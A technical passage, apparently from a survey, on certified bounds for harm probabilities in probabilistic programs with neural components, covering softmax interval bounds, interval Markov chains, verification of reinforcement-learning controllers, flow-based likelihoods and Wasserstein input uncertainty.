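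Scarbro and Mangal (2026) note in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a new controller changes how often the system visits each state but not the error rates for each state. New weather does change those rates, and the intervals protect only against changes that stay inside them. Scarbro and Mangal let the rates vary within the intervals at every step, which also covers mild dependence between frames but not strong dependence. If one misreading makes the next almost certain, the error rate after a misreading is close to 1, far above an interval around 0.3.

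### Reducing the cost of a decision

With few inputs, the best choice is usually to split along the decision boundary, as in the earlier sections, since this reduces $m$ directly.

The analysis can also merge the branches soon after the decision, as PROLIP does for unstable ReLUs. This limits the number of paths, but the merged set may include states that neither branch can produce. If one branch steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an interval that contains both positions also contains the obstacle. It is safer to keep such branches apart until the car has passed the obstacle, or to bound the harm probability of each branch separately and merge only the bounds.

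The designer can also randomize the decision near the boundary, for example by raising the probability of braking steadily from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses a band of width $w$. A softmax gives a smooth version of this. If the margins in a box span a width $\delta$ inside the band, only a fraction $\delta/w$ of the box's probability is undecided, instead of all of it. But the band contains many more boxes, with a total probability of about $\rho w$, so the undecided mass is about $\rho w \times \delta/w = \rho\delta$. A hard decision on a uniform grid leaves the same mass undecided, about 0.033 for the sensors on the 30 × 30 grid.

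Randomising helps where the margin is nearly flat around zero. There $\delta$ is small, so little of each box's probability is undecided, whereas a hard decision could leave the whole region undecided. The resulting bound applies only if the deployed system also randomises, which means it will sometimes take the lower-scoring branch.

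## Softmax outputs used as the probabilities of random choices

Many networks already randomise their decisions. A language model draws its next word at random, and so do many controllers with their next action, using probabilities that the network computes from scores. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_K$, softmax gives option $j$ the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{x_i - x_j}}.$$

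In a program, the step looks like this:

```
x = network(state)
a = draw category with probabilities softmax(x)
```

An analysis can follow every option and multiply the weight of each branch by the option's probability, so that the only remaining uncertainty about the choice is the size of that probability. This is simpler than treating the random value behind this draw as another input and splitting its range, which would leave boxes on the border between two options undecided.

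### The range of one probability

Suppose bound propagation shows that each score $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The probability $p_j$ rises with its own score and falls with every other score. It is therefore lowest when $x_j$ is at its minimum and all the others are at their maxima, and highest in the opposite case:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{u_i - l_j}} \;\le\; p_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{l_i - u_j}}.$$

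These limits are exact if the scores can take every combination of values in their intervals. Scores that depend on the same inputs usually can't, so bounding their differences directly can give tighter limits. Suppose two scores each range over [0, 1] but never differ by more than 0.2. The separate intervals allow differences from −1 to 1, which puts each probability between 0.269 and 0.731. Bounding the difference directly gives [−0.2, 0.2], which puts each probability between 0.450 and 0.550.

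### Making the probabilities sum to one

Bounding each option separately also ignores that the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a controller has three actions, which lead to harm with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and each score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each action then has a probability between 0.155 and 0.576. Multiplying each action's upper limit by its harm probability and summing gives an upper bound of 0.864 on the probability of harm. But the three upper limits add up to 1.73, so no distribution can reach them all.

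A greedy procedure finds the most harmful distribution that stays within the intervals and sums to one:

1. Give every action its lower limit. This uses up 0.466 and leaves 0.534.
2. Raise the most harmful action towards its upper limit. It takes 0.421 and reaches 0.576.
3. Give what is left to the next most harmful action, and so on down the list. The second action takes the remaining 0.113 and reaches 0.269, and the third stays at 0.155.

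The harm probability is then 0.668. It can't be higher, because any further shift would move probability from a more harmful action to a less harmful one. Starting with the least harmful action instead gives the lower bound.

Softmax can't produce this distribution, because it makes the first action 3.7 times as probable as the third, and scores that differ by at most 1 allow a ratio of at most $e \approx 2.72$. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact extreme of the average harm. Raising an action's score moves the average towards that action's own harm probability, so at the maximum, actions more harmful than the average have their highest scores and less harmful actions have their lowest. The average isn't known in advance, but once the actions are sorted by harm, there are only $K+1$ places to divide them, and a computer can try them all.

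| Method | Bounds on harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.233–0.864 | 0.631 |
| Intervals that sum to one | 0.332–0.668 | 0.337 |
| Exact softmax range | 0.354–0.646 | 0.291 |

No sound method that uses only the score intervals can improve on the last row. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi developed the calculation for transformers, whose attention layers also average values with softmax weights. On small classifiers distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, it gave robustness proofs for 78% of correctly classified images, compared with 20% for CROWN.

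### Bounds that follow the scores

All of these limits are constant over a box of inputs, but the probability of harm depends on the average of $p_j$ over the box, where high values in one part offset low values in another. Bounds that vary with the scores can account for this offsetting.

Earlier transformer verifiers broke softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, and enclosed each piece between straight lines, so the errors accumulated. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that, for improbable options, this method's upper bound was at least ten times as far from the true value as the constant limit. They instead enclose softmax between two curves, a convex one below and a concave one above. Any tangent to either curve is also a sound linear bound, so the analysis replaces a curve with a line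 only once.

The gain can be large on small boxes. Suppose the score difference between two options is uniformly distributed over [−0.2, 0.2]. The average of a line over this interval is its value at the midpoint, where the two tangents have values of 0.4975 and 0.5025. The average probability of each option therefore lies between those values, a gap of 0.005, whereas the constant limits left a gap of 0.1. For a difference uniformly distributed over [−2, 2], the tangents bound the average probability between 0.324 and 0.665, and the constants between 0.119 and 0.881.

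In a real program, the network's own relaxation adds error, and the averaging works only if the harm that follows each option is constant throughout the box. The tangents also help in ordinary verification. On one attention-based digit classifier, Wei and colleagues proved robustness for 30% of the test images with the older lines and for 72% with their best tangents.

### How far apart two output distributions can be

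Sometimes the analyst knows only that each score is accurate to within some error $\delta$. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that when the scores change, the softmax output changes by at most half as much, with both changes measured in the same $\ell_p$ norm. An error of at most $\delta$ in every score therefore causes an error of at most $\delta/2$ in every probability. No Lipschitz constant below 1/2 is valid for all scores. Many papers had assumed a constant of 1, which makes their bounds twice as wide as necessary.

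The same limit applies to any group of options. A group behaves like a single option whose score is the logarithm of the sum of its members' exponentials, and this pooled score also changes by at most $\delta$. The difference between the group's pooled score and that of the remaining options therefore changes by at most $2\delta$. With two options, the probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the score difference, so the group's probability changes by at most $\delta/2$. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, is therefore also at most $\delta/2$.

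If the options' harm probabilities range from $h_{\min}$ to $h_{\max}$, the harm probability changes by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min}).$$

For the three actions, equal scores give a harm probability of 0.5, and an error of up to 0.5 in each score can change that probability by at most 0.2. The resulting interval, 0.3 to 0.7, is much narrower than the one from separate intervals. It is a little wider than the other two in the table, but it takes almost no work to compute.

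Many programs divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At temperature $T$ the constant is $1/(2T)$, so at $T = 0.1$ a score error of 0.01 can shift a probability by up to 0.05. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always picks the option with the largest score, and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

### Markov models with interval probabilities

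When a program repeats such choices in a loop, the analyst can divide its states into cells and compute an interval for the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell. The result is an interval Markov chain. An interval Markov decision process also has a choice between several sets of intervals in each cell. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that without this choice, the process reduces to an interval Markov chain.

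To bound the harm probability, we can imagine that nature acts as an opponent and picks a distribution at every step, subject to the intervals and to a total of one. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of harm within $k$ steps that nature can achieve from cell $s$. It is always 1 in a cell that contains any harmful state. Elsewhere $V_0(s) = 0$ and

$$V_k(s) = \max_p \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

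This calculation is called value iteration. The greedy procedure above computes each maximum, with the values $V_{k-1}(s')$ in place of the actions' harm probabilities. If a cell has several sets of intervals, the analyst runs the procedure on each and keeps the largest result. For a lower bound, the analyst takes minima throughout and counts a cell as harmful only if every state in it is harmful.

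The analysis allows a different distribution each time the run returns to a cell. The bound is still sound, but it also covers sequences of distributions that no single network would produce.

### How the gap grows with time

Narrow intervals can widen a great deal over a long run. If a system survives each step with a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, it survives 100 steps with a probability between $0.98^{100} \approx 0.133$ and $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$, so the interval's width grows from 0.01 to 0.233. If the true probability could be 0.98 at every step or 0.99 at every step, this interval is exact, and only tighter bounds on the single-step probability can narrow it.

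The gap is widest, at about 0.25, after 69 steps, and then narrows only because harm becomes almost certain. For a system that rarely fails, a gap of $w$ per step becomes about $nw$ after $n$ steps. An analyst who wants a gap of 0.01 after 100 steps therefore needs a gap of about 0.0001 per step. Nair's result implies that knowing every score to within ±0.0001 is always enough, but most bounds on a whole cell of states are far less precise.

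### Verifying neural controllers

The main work on this problem concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began with deterministic controllers. The randomness came from faults that made the system carry out an action twice with probability 0.2. Their tool, MOSAIC, splits boxes of states until the network chooses a single action throughout each box. The fault probability is an exact number, so an ordinary Markov decision process is enough.

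They applied it to two standard balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for seven time steps. The pendulum model grew to about 160,000 states and took about 50 minutes, while the cart model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero.

A controller with a softmax output needs intervals, because its action probabilities vary within a cell. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle it as follows:

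1. Find the lowest and highest value of each score over a cell by mixed-integer programming, which gives every ReLU an on/off variable.
2. Turn the score limits into an interval for each action's probability.
3. If the widest interval exceeds a chosen limit, split the cell and try again. Sampled probabilities guide the choice of cut.
4. Compute a set that contains every state each action can lead to, and treat that set as a new cell.
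5. Repeat up to the time horizon, then run value iteration.

The formula printed for step 2 has a stray "1 −" in front of the other actions' score limits, so anyone reimplementing the method should use the range given earlier.

The controllers had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. These are some of the upper bounds on failure:

| Task | Steps | Widest interval allowed | Cell shape | Reuses larger cells | Upper bound | Minutes |
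|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | Boxes | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | Octagons | Yes | 0.0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.5 | Boxes | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.33 | Boxes | No | 0.040 | 176 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.33 | Octagons | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.5 | Boxes | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

"Reuses larger cells" means that the tool replaces a new cell with an earlier one that contains it, which saves time but loses precision. The cruise controller is the same in all three rows, but changing the settings lowers its bound from 0.62 to 0.031. Even 0.031 may be far too high, and the method gives no lower bound to compare it with. The horizons are short, and most are the longest that the tool could handle in three hours.

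The zero bound for the bouncing ball is also less informative than it looks, because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. If the bound is exactly zero, no sequence of 20 actions can make the ball stop, so the controller's choices don't matter over that horizon. Otherwise, the zero comes from rounding.

### Work since 2022

Recent work has mostly moved away from this combination of continuous states, softmax choices and proved bounds. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) verifies a particular random policy in an environment already written as a Markov decision process. Each state there is a single input, so softmax gives exact probabilities and the analysis needs no intervals. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study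 controllers with memory. They sample the memory states a controller can reach, so their error bounds are statistical and hold with high confidence.

The main comparison in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) includes only three methods that cover more than a single decision, and Bacci and Parker's is not one of them. The survey finds no standard benchmarks for longer runs and identifies scale as the main bottleneck. It also lists long horizons, rare events and transformers as open problems, the last partly because softmax breaks the piecewise-linear structure that many verifiers rely on.

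*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* has the largest-scale analysis of generators that resemble language models. Besides the manufacturing planner described earlier, it analyses an 87-million-parameter model that generates molecules as strings from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Each starting string led to a Markov chain with 13,150 states on average, and building the chain took about eight minutes. As with the planner, the whole gap comes from dropped continuations, and it can be large. For the 90 starting strings that produced at least one valid molecule, the retained paths to a complete string held only about a quarter of the probability on average.

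### Rare choices

A small absolute error can be much larger than the probability of a rare harmful choice. Suppose a controller swerves with a probability of one in a million, and each score is accurate to within 0.1. The Lipschitz limit allows the probability to rise by up to 0.05, which is too loose to be useful here. But the logarithm of $p_j$ is the score $x_j$ minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, and both terms change by at most 0.1. The probability can therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so it is at most about 1.22 in a million.

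Errors of up to $\delta$ in the scores change a probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta}$. This factor is 7.4 for an error of 1 and about 400 for an error of 3, so rare choices need fairly tight score bounds. Relative errors do not build up over time the way absolute errors do. If the probability of harm at each step is between 0.82 and 1.22 in a million, then the probability after 100 steps is between about 82 and 122 in a million. Rounding the upper bound at each step to 0.001 would give an upper bound of 0.095 after 100 steps.

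Dropping improbable branches causes the same problem. The manufacturing planner must put shaping operations before finishing ones, and with the best-trained version, none of the paths the analysis kept broke this rule. But the dropped paths held 2.6% of the probability on average, so the proved upper bound on the probability of a violation is 0.026 rather than zero. Lowering the cut-off for a single token from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced the dropped share only from 2.5% to 1.9% on a sample of inputs, because the model spreads the remaining probability over many very improbable continuations.

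A remedy that needs less computation is to bound the probability of harm after a dropped branch. If the analyst could prove that this probability is at most 0.001, the dropped 2.6% would add only 0.000026 to the upper bound.

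## Neural likelihoods and flow densities in conditioning statements

A network can also supply the weight of an observation. A program may draw the state of a road, use a network to predict what a sensor should read in that state, and weight the run by the density of the actual reading $y$:

```
state = draw from prior
m, s  = network(state)
observe y from Normal(mean m, standard deviation s)
```

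The harm probability is now a posterior probability, which is a ratio, and errors in the network's bounds affect both its numerator and its denominator. A density is also not capped at 1, so a single box can have a very large weight.

### Dividing one uncertain total by another

Let $H$ be the total weight of the harmful runs and $S$ that of the safe ones. The end-to-end bound given earlier is computed from separate bounds on $H$ and $S$, so its upper limit is $H^+/(H^+ + S^-)$. A more obvious method is to bound the normalising constant $Z = H + S$ and divide the interval for $H$ by the interval for $Z$. The result is sound but looser, because its upper limit uses the largest possible $H$ in the numerator and the smallest possible $H$ in the denominator.

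Suppose $H = 0.1$ and $S = 0.9$, but the analyst knows each only to within a factor of $e \approx 2.72$. Comparing $H$ with $S$ puts the posterior between 0.015 and 0.45. Dividing the interval for $H$ by the interval for $H + S$ puts it between 0.014 and 0.74. If $H$ and $S$ were both 0.5, the upper limit would be 0.88 by comparison and 3.7 by division.

### How the error grows with the number of observations

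Independent observations multiply a run's weight, so their log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the densities) add up. If the analyst knows each of $n$ log-likelihoods to within $\delta$, the weight of a run is known to within a factor of $e^{n\delta}$. In the worst case, every harmful run has its highest weight and every safe run its lowest. The posterior odds $H/S$ are therefore known only to within a factor of

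$$e^{2n\delta}.$$

With 20 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, this factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$. In the example above, a posterior of 0.10 becomes the interval from 0.015 to 0.45. To know the odds to within 10%, the analyst needs $\delta \le 0.0024$ for 20 observations and $\delta \le 0.00005$ for 1,000.

Bounding the sum of the log-likelihoods as one function can remove much of this error. Suppose that 100 readings have a standard deviation of 1 and share an unknown mean $\theta$, and that a box contains the values of $\theta$ within 0.05 of the average reading $\bar y$. Raising $\theta$ makes the high readings more likely and the low ones less likely, and these changes cancel in the sum. Bounding each log-likelihood separately loses this cancellation, and the widths of the 100 intervals add up to about 8, a factor of 3,000 in the weight. But the sum depends on $\theta$ only through $-100(\bar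 y - \theta)^2/2$, which varies by 0.125 over the box, a factor of 1.13. The same holds if $\theta$ is the output of a network.

### Gaussians with a variance computed by a network

Bound propagation gives an interval for the mean $m$ and another for the standard deviation $s$. For the upper limit on the density, the analyst puts $m$ as close to the reading as its interval allows. If the distance between them is then $a$, the density is highest at $s = a$, so the analyst picks the value of $s$ in its interval nearest to $a$. For the lower limit, the analyst puts $m$ as far from the reading as its interval allows and uses whichever end of the interval for $s$ gives the lower density.

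If $a$ is positive, the density cannot exceed $0.242/a$, however small $s$ is. If the interval for the mean contains the reading, $a$ is 0 and the upper limit on the density is $0.399/s^-$, where $s^-$ is the lower limit on $s$. This upper limit goes to infinity as $s^-$ approaches zero.

The bound can be very loose even when the true total weight is moderate. Suppose $m$ is uniform on [0, 1], $s$ is 0.001 and the reading is 0.55. The total weight is almost exactly 1, but with ten equal boxes, the box from 0.5 to 0.6 alone adds $0.1 \times 399 \approx 40$ to the upper bound. The bound becomes useful only when the boxes around the reading are about as narrow as $s$.

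The true normalizing constant is sometimes infinite. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) gives a program that draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, draws a variance $x$ from a gamma distribution with shape $u$, and observes the value 0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $x$. Near $x = 0$, the density of the observation grows like $x^{-1/2}$ and the prior density behaves like $x^{u-1}$. The integral of their product is infinite whenever $u \le 0.5$, so the ratio that should define the posterior does not exist.

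If the reading were 0.01 instead of 0, the density could not exceed 24.2 and the total would be finite. Saad points out that a reading that causes this failure has probability zero under the model. The failure can still occur with real data, because instruments round their readings and exact zeros are common.

### Totals that may be infinite or zero

Unbounded inputs can cause the same failure. Another of Saad's programs draws $x$ from a standard normal distribution and multiplies the weight by $e^{x^2}$, which grows faster than the normal density falls. A ReLU network that computes $m$ and $\log s$ from Gaussian inputs cannot cause this failure. Its outputs grow at most linearly, so the weight is at most $e^{b + c|x|}$ for some constants $b$ and $c$, which has a finite average.

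The interval analysis may still return an infinite upper bound. Beutner and colleagues note that if the weight is unbounded, it is unbounded on at least one interval trace in any finite set that covers the draws. The analyst can bound the tail with a formula instead. For one standard normal draw, the runs with $x > R$ have a total weight of at most

$$e^{b + c^2/2}\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(R - c)\bigr),$$

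where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $b = 0$, $c = 2$ and $R = 8$, this is about $7 \times 10^{-9}$.

The effect of any remaining infinite limit depends on the region where it occurs. If the region is provably safe, only $S^+$ is infinite, so the lower bound on the posterior falls to 0 and the upper bound is unaffected. If the region is provably harmful, the upper bound rises to 1 and the lower bound is unaffected. If the region is undecided, the result is the useless interval from 0 to 1.

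If the lower limit on the normalising constant is zero, $H^-$ and $S^-$ are both zero, and the interval is also from 0 to 1. The analyst then has no proof that the posterior exists, because *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) explains that normalising requires a finite, nonzero constant. If only $S^-$ is zero, the interval's lower bound can still be informative.

One cause of a zero is numerical underflow, which is easy to fix. A reading ten standard deviations from its prediction contributes about −50 to the log-likelihood. Twenty such readings contribute about −1,000, and double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-1000}$ to 0. Adding the same constant to every run's log-weight before exponentiating avoids the underflow and leaves the ratio unchanged.

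Exact conditions are harder to handle. If a program draws two continuous values and requires that $2x - y$ equal a given number, almost every run has weight 0, so the total weight is also 0. Saad notes that some systems make users add a little artificial noise, which changes the model and therefore the posterior.

### When the ratio is the wrong quantity

A tight bound on $H/(H+S)$ is useful only if that ratio is the probability the analyst wants. In one of Saad's examples, a program flips a coin and observes two uniform readings in one branch and one in the other. Every density is 1, so the ratio gives each branch a posterior of 0.5. But if the readings are in metres, converting them to centimetres changes each density to 0.01, and the branch with one reading gets a posterior of 0.99. Replacing each reading with a small interval around it and shrinking the intervals gives that branch a probability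 of 1 in the limit.

This problem arises when a classifier in the program decides whether to take a second reading. The program's author needs to fix this before anyone bounds the program, for example by giving every branch the same number of continuous observations.

### Normalizing flows

A Gaussian is too simple for many observations. A normalizing flow is an invertible network $F$ that turns an observation $y$ into a vector $z$ of the same size with a simple density $p_Z$, usually a standard normal. The density of $y$ follows from the change-of-variables formula:

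$$\log p(y) = \log p_Z(F(y)) + \log\lvert\det J_F(y)\rvert.$$

Here $J_F$ is the Jacobian of $F$, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $F$ scales volume near $y$. For example, if $F(y) = 2y$ in one dimension, then $p(y) = 2\,p_Z(2y)$.

The analysis needs this formula only if the program weights a run by the flow's density. A program that only samples from a flow draws $z$ and applies the inverse network, so the analysis can treat the flow like any other generator. In an observation, $y$ is fixed and $F$ also takes the program's state as input, so the bounds must hold for every state in the box. If $F$ did not depend on the state, the density would be the same for every run and would cancel when the posterior is normalized.

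Computing a determinant directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coordinates. *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015) therefore called for transformations whose determinants are fast to compute, and the common layer types differ mainly in how they make this possible.

**Coupling layers.** A coupling layer leaves some coordinates $y_1$ unchanged and transforms the rest:

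$$z_1 = y_1, \qquad z_2 = y_2\,e^{s(y_1)} + t(y_1),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are ordinary networks. The Jacobian is triangular, so the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of $s$, as *Principal Component Density Estimation for Scenario Generation Using Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows. Bound propagation can bound that sum directly. If $s$ is always 0, the layer is called additive, its log-determinant is 0, and this term causes no error at all.

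Bounding the whole log-density at once can give tighter bounds than bounding its terms separately. Suppose that $y = (0.5, 1)$ and that, over a box of states, $s$ lies in [0.2, 0.3] and $t$ in [−0.1, 0.1]. With a standard normal $p_Z$, bounding the two terms of the formula separately puts the log-density between −2.81 and −2.29. But a larger $s$ raises the determinant and also moves $z_2$ further from 0, which lowers $p_Z$. Bounding the sum as one function accounts for these opposing effects and gives −2.71 to −2.39, which reduces the width from 0.52 to 0.32.

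**Autoregressive layers.** These transform each coordinate using the ones before it. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *NF-ULA*, write coupling and autoregressive layers in one form:

$$z_j = \varphi_j(y_{<j})\,y_j + \eta_j(y_{<j}).$$

The log-determinant is the sum of the terms $\log|\varphi_j|$. To bound it from below, the analyst must show that no $\varphi_j$ comes close to zero. Cai and colleagues prove that if every $\varphi_j$ is bounded and $z$ is standard normal, the flow's density is bounded everywhere, so no observation can have an infinite weight. But this bound may be too loose to use. With two coordinates, eight layers and scales of up to 2, it is $2^{16}/(2\pi) \approx 10{,}400$.

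**Residual layers.** A residual layer computes $F(y) = y + g(y)$, and it is invertible if $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, prove that with $d$ coordinates the log-determinant of one layer lies between

$$d\,\ln(1 - L) \quad\text{and}\quad d\,\ln(1 + L).$$

For ten layers with two coordinates and $L = 0.9$, the total lies between −46 and 13, a range too wide to be useful. Splitting the box hardly helps, because the interval stays wide even at a single point unless $g$ is nearly flat there.

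A power series in the Jacobian $J_g$ is more precise. The log-determinant equals $\text{tr}(J_g) - \text{tr}(J_g^2)/2 + \text{tr}(J_g^3)/3 - \dots$, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The same paper bounds the error of stopping after any number of terms. With two coordinates and ten terms, the error is at most 0.00016 for $L = 0.5$ and 0.37 for $L = 0.9$. The analyst must still bound the terms over the box. For two or three coordinates, bounding the determinant from the intervals for the partial derivatives is simpler.

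The standard software estimates these log-determinants, using random vectors to approximate the traces. The estimator in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) also stops the series at a random point, a method that *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) calls "Russian roulette". The estimated log-likelihood is correct on average, but its exponential is too high on average, so using it to weight a program changes the posterior. The training procedure can also underestimate the norms of the weight matrices, so a proof must include a separate check that $L$ is below 1.

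*Jacobian Determinant of Normalizing Flows* (2021) gives a cruder upper bound for other kinds of layer. If layer $l$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $K_l$, the total log-determinant is at most $d \sum_l \log K_l$. The same argument applied to the inverse gives a lower bound.

### Flows that stop being invertible

The change-of-variables formula assumes an invertible network, and rounding errors can break that assumption. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) ran images through Glow, a flow trained on small photographs, and then through its inverse. The reconstruction error was infinite for every image of random noise and for 37% of texture images, but never for photographs like those used in training. A residual flow had no infinite errors on any of the eight data sets tested.

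They trace the difference to the layers. Additive coupling layers have Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere, in both directions, while coupling layers that also rescale have them only on bounded regions. Keeping the scale between 0.5 and 1 made these flows more stable but didn't remove the problem. This restriction also limits each scaled coordinate's share of the log-determinant to between −0.69 and 0 per layer, for any box.

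If a flow stopped being invertible, a certified bound on the computed weights would still be correct. But the weights would no longer be densities of the distribution the flow samples from, so the ratio would not be the posterior of the intended model.

### Decoders with hidden variables

A latent-variable decoder draws a hidden vector $z$ and uses a network to compute the distribution of the observation given $z$. The likelihood is then itself an integral:

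$$p(y \mid \text{state}) = \int p(y \mid z, \text{state})\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The analyst can bound the integral over $z$ by splitting the space of $z$ into boxes, as for any other draw. If each observation has its own hidden vector, bounding the integrals one at a time takes much less computation. For 20 observations with two hidden values each, and the range of each value cut into 100 intervals, this takes 200,000 cells for every box of states. Splitting all 40 hidden values together would take $10^{80}$ cells.

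Images are also out of reach because uncertainty in the log-likelihood adds up across pixels. Take an image of 784 pixels with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each, where a typical pixel is 0.1 from its predicted value. If bound propagation bounds every prediction to within 0.01, which is very good, the log-likelihood of a pixel is uncertain by about 0.1. Over the whole image, the uncertainty is about 80, so the weight is known only to within a factor of about $10^{34}$.

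Developers usually train decoders by maximising the evidence lower bound on the log-likelihood. This bound can't replace the integral here, because lower bounds on both $H$ and $S$ do not bound their ratio. Beutner and colleagues mention a method by Grosse and others that encloses such an integral between two random bounds, but these bounds hold only with high probability. No published verifier seems to compute certified bounds on a decoder's likelihood.

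### What verifiers do with flows today

The closest published tool, *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024), uses a flow to describe a network's inputs. It builds the flow from layers with a constant determinant, such as additive coupling layers, and replaces the normal distribution of $z$ with a Laplace distribution. The log-density is then piecewise linear, which suits solvers for linear arithmetic. The densest set of inputs with a given probability corresponds to a diamond-shaped region with flat faces in the space of $z$.

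A separate flow was trained for each digit on images of handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The verifier then checked whether a classifier is always confident when it reports a particular digit. Without a flow, the verifier's counterexamples were noise. When the search was restricted to the densest 1% of the flow's distribution, the counterexamples looked like real digits.

Abu Zaid and colleagues measured how quickly two verifiers, Marabou and ERAN, could prove that part of this 1% region is always classified as a zero. Both took seconds, and their running times grew linearly with the depth of the classifier, up to 15 layers. On larger input regions, Marabou reached the 200-second time limit on a problem that ERAN solved in 20 milliseconds. ERAN could not take the whole 1% region as input because the region is not a zonotope. Even a proof for the whole region would leave 99% of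 the probability undecided.

VeriFlow restricts the inputs and does not bound a posterior. *Efficient CDF Approximations for Normalizing Flows* (2022) only estimates the probability that a flow assigns to a region. In *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference*, Lee, Rival and Yang (2022) analyse 13 Pyro programs, some with deep networks, and prove which parts of their densities are differentiable, but they do not bound the densities. No published tool appears to bound a flow's density over a box and propagate the result into a posterior, although bound propagation already handles most of the operations involved.

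### Ways to narrow the interval

The most useful change is often to treat a reading as the rounded value that it is. If a sensor reports to the nearest 0.1, the program can weight a run by the probability of the interval of width 0.1 around the reading:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{y + 0.05 - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y - 0.05 - m}{s}\right).$$

This weight is at most 1, so a tiny $s$ cannot make it very large, the totals are always finite and the choice of units no longer matters. In the earlier example with $s = 0.001$ and ten boxes, the upper bound on the total weight was too high by a factor of 40. If the reading of 0.55 instead stands for any value from 0.5 to 0.6, the bound is too high by a factor of only 2.

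The program can keep weights away from zero by modeling sensor faults. Suppose a sensor has 100 possible readings and returns one uniformly at random 1% of the time. Every reading then has a probability of at least 0.0001, and no single reading can change the posterior odds by more than a factor of 10,000. The fault rate should be realistic, because adding faults only to help the analysis changes the posterior.

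Summarising the data reduces $n$. In the example of 100 readings with a common mean and a known standard deviation, the average contains all the information about the mean, so the program can observe the average once, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Leaving observations out also tightens the bound, but the result is a posterior given less data, which may be higher or lower than the posterior given all of it.

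The rule of splitting the most likely box first should change too. With observations, a box of volume $v$ contributes up to $v\,w^+$ to the uncertainty if it is undecided and $v\,(w^+ - w^-)$ if it is decided, so even a box that is certainly safe may need splitting. Suppose a state is uniform between 0 and 10, and 100 readings with a standard deviation of 1 determine it to within about 0.2. Nearly all the weight then lies in 4% of the range, and one crude upper limit may be enough for each large box outside that region. As with the regression trees, the analyst can use sampling to find the important region without weakening the proof.

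## Allowing for error in the input distribution with Wasserstein distance

Every bound so far assumes that the program draws its inputs from the right distribution. In practice, people estimate that distribution from data or choose it for convenience. If it is wrong, a correct proof can still lead to the wrong verdict, as in the fairness benchmark that included people who could not exist.

Such errors also tend to make the chosen design look safer than it is. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) describe this effect as the "optimizer's curse" in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A designer who compares several controllers under an estimated distribution and picks the one that looks safest tends to pick one whose risk was underestimated.

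We can allow for error in the assumed input distribution by bounding the harm probability for every distribution close to it. P-boxes do this for one quantity at a time, while Wasserstein distance applies to the joint distribution of all the inputs.

### The cost of moving probability

Let $Q$ be the assumed distribution and $P$ the true one. A transport plan turns $Q$ into $P$ by moving probability from place to place, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

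$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|x-y\|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions in which $x$ follows $Q$ and $y$ follows $P$.

Suppose under $Q$ a reading is 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5. If the true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the plan must move 0.1 of the probability a distance of 1, so $W = 0.1$. If the probabilities are right but the lower reading is really 0.2, half the probability moves a distance of 0.2, and $W$ is again 0.1. The same limit on $W$ therefore covers both rare large errors and frequent small ones.

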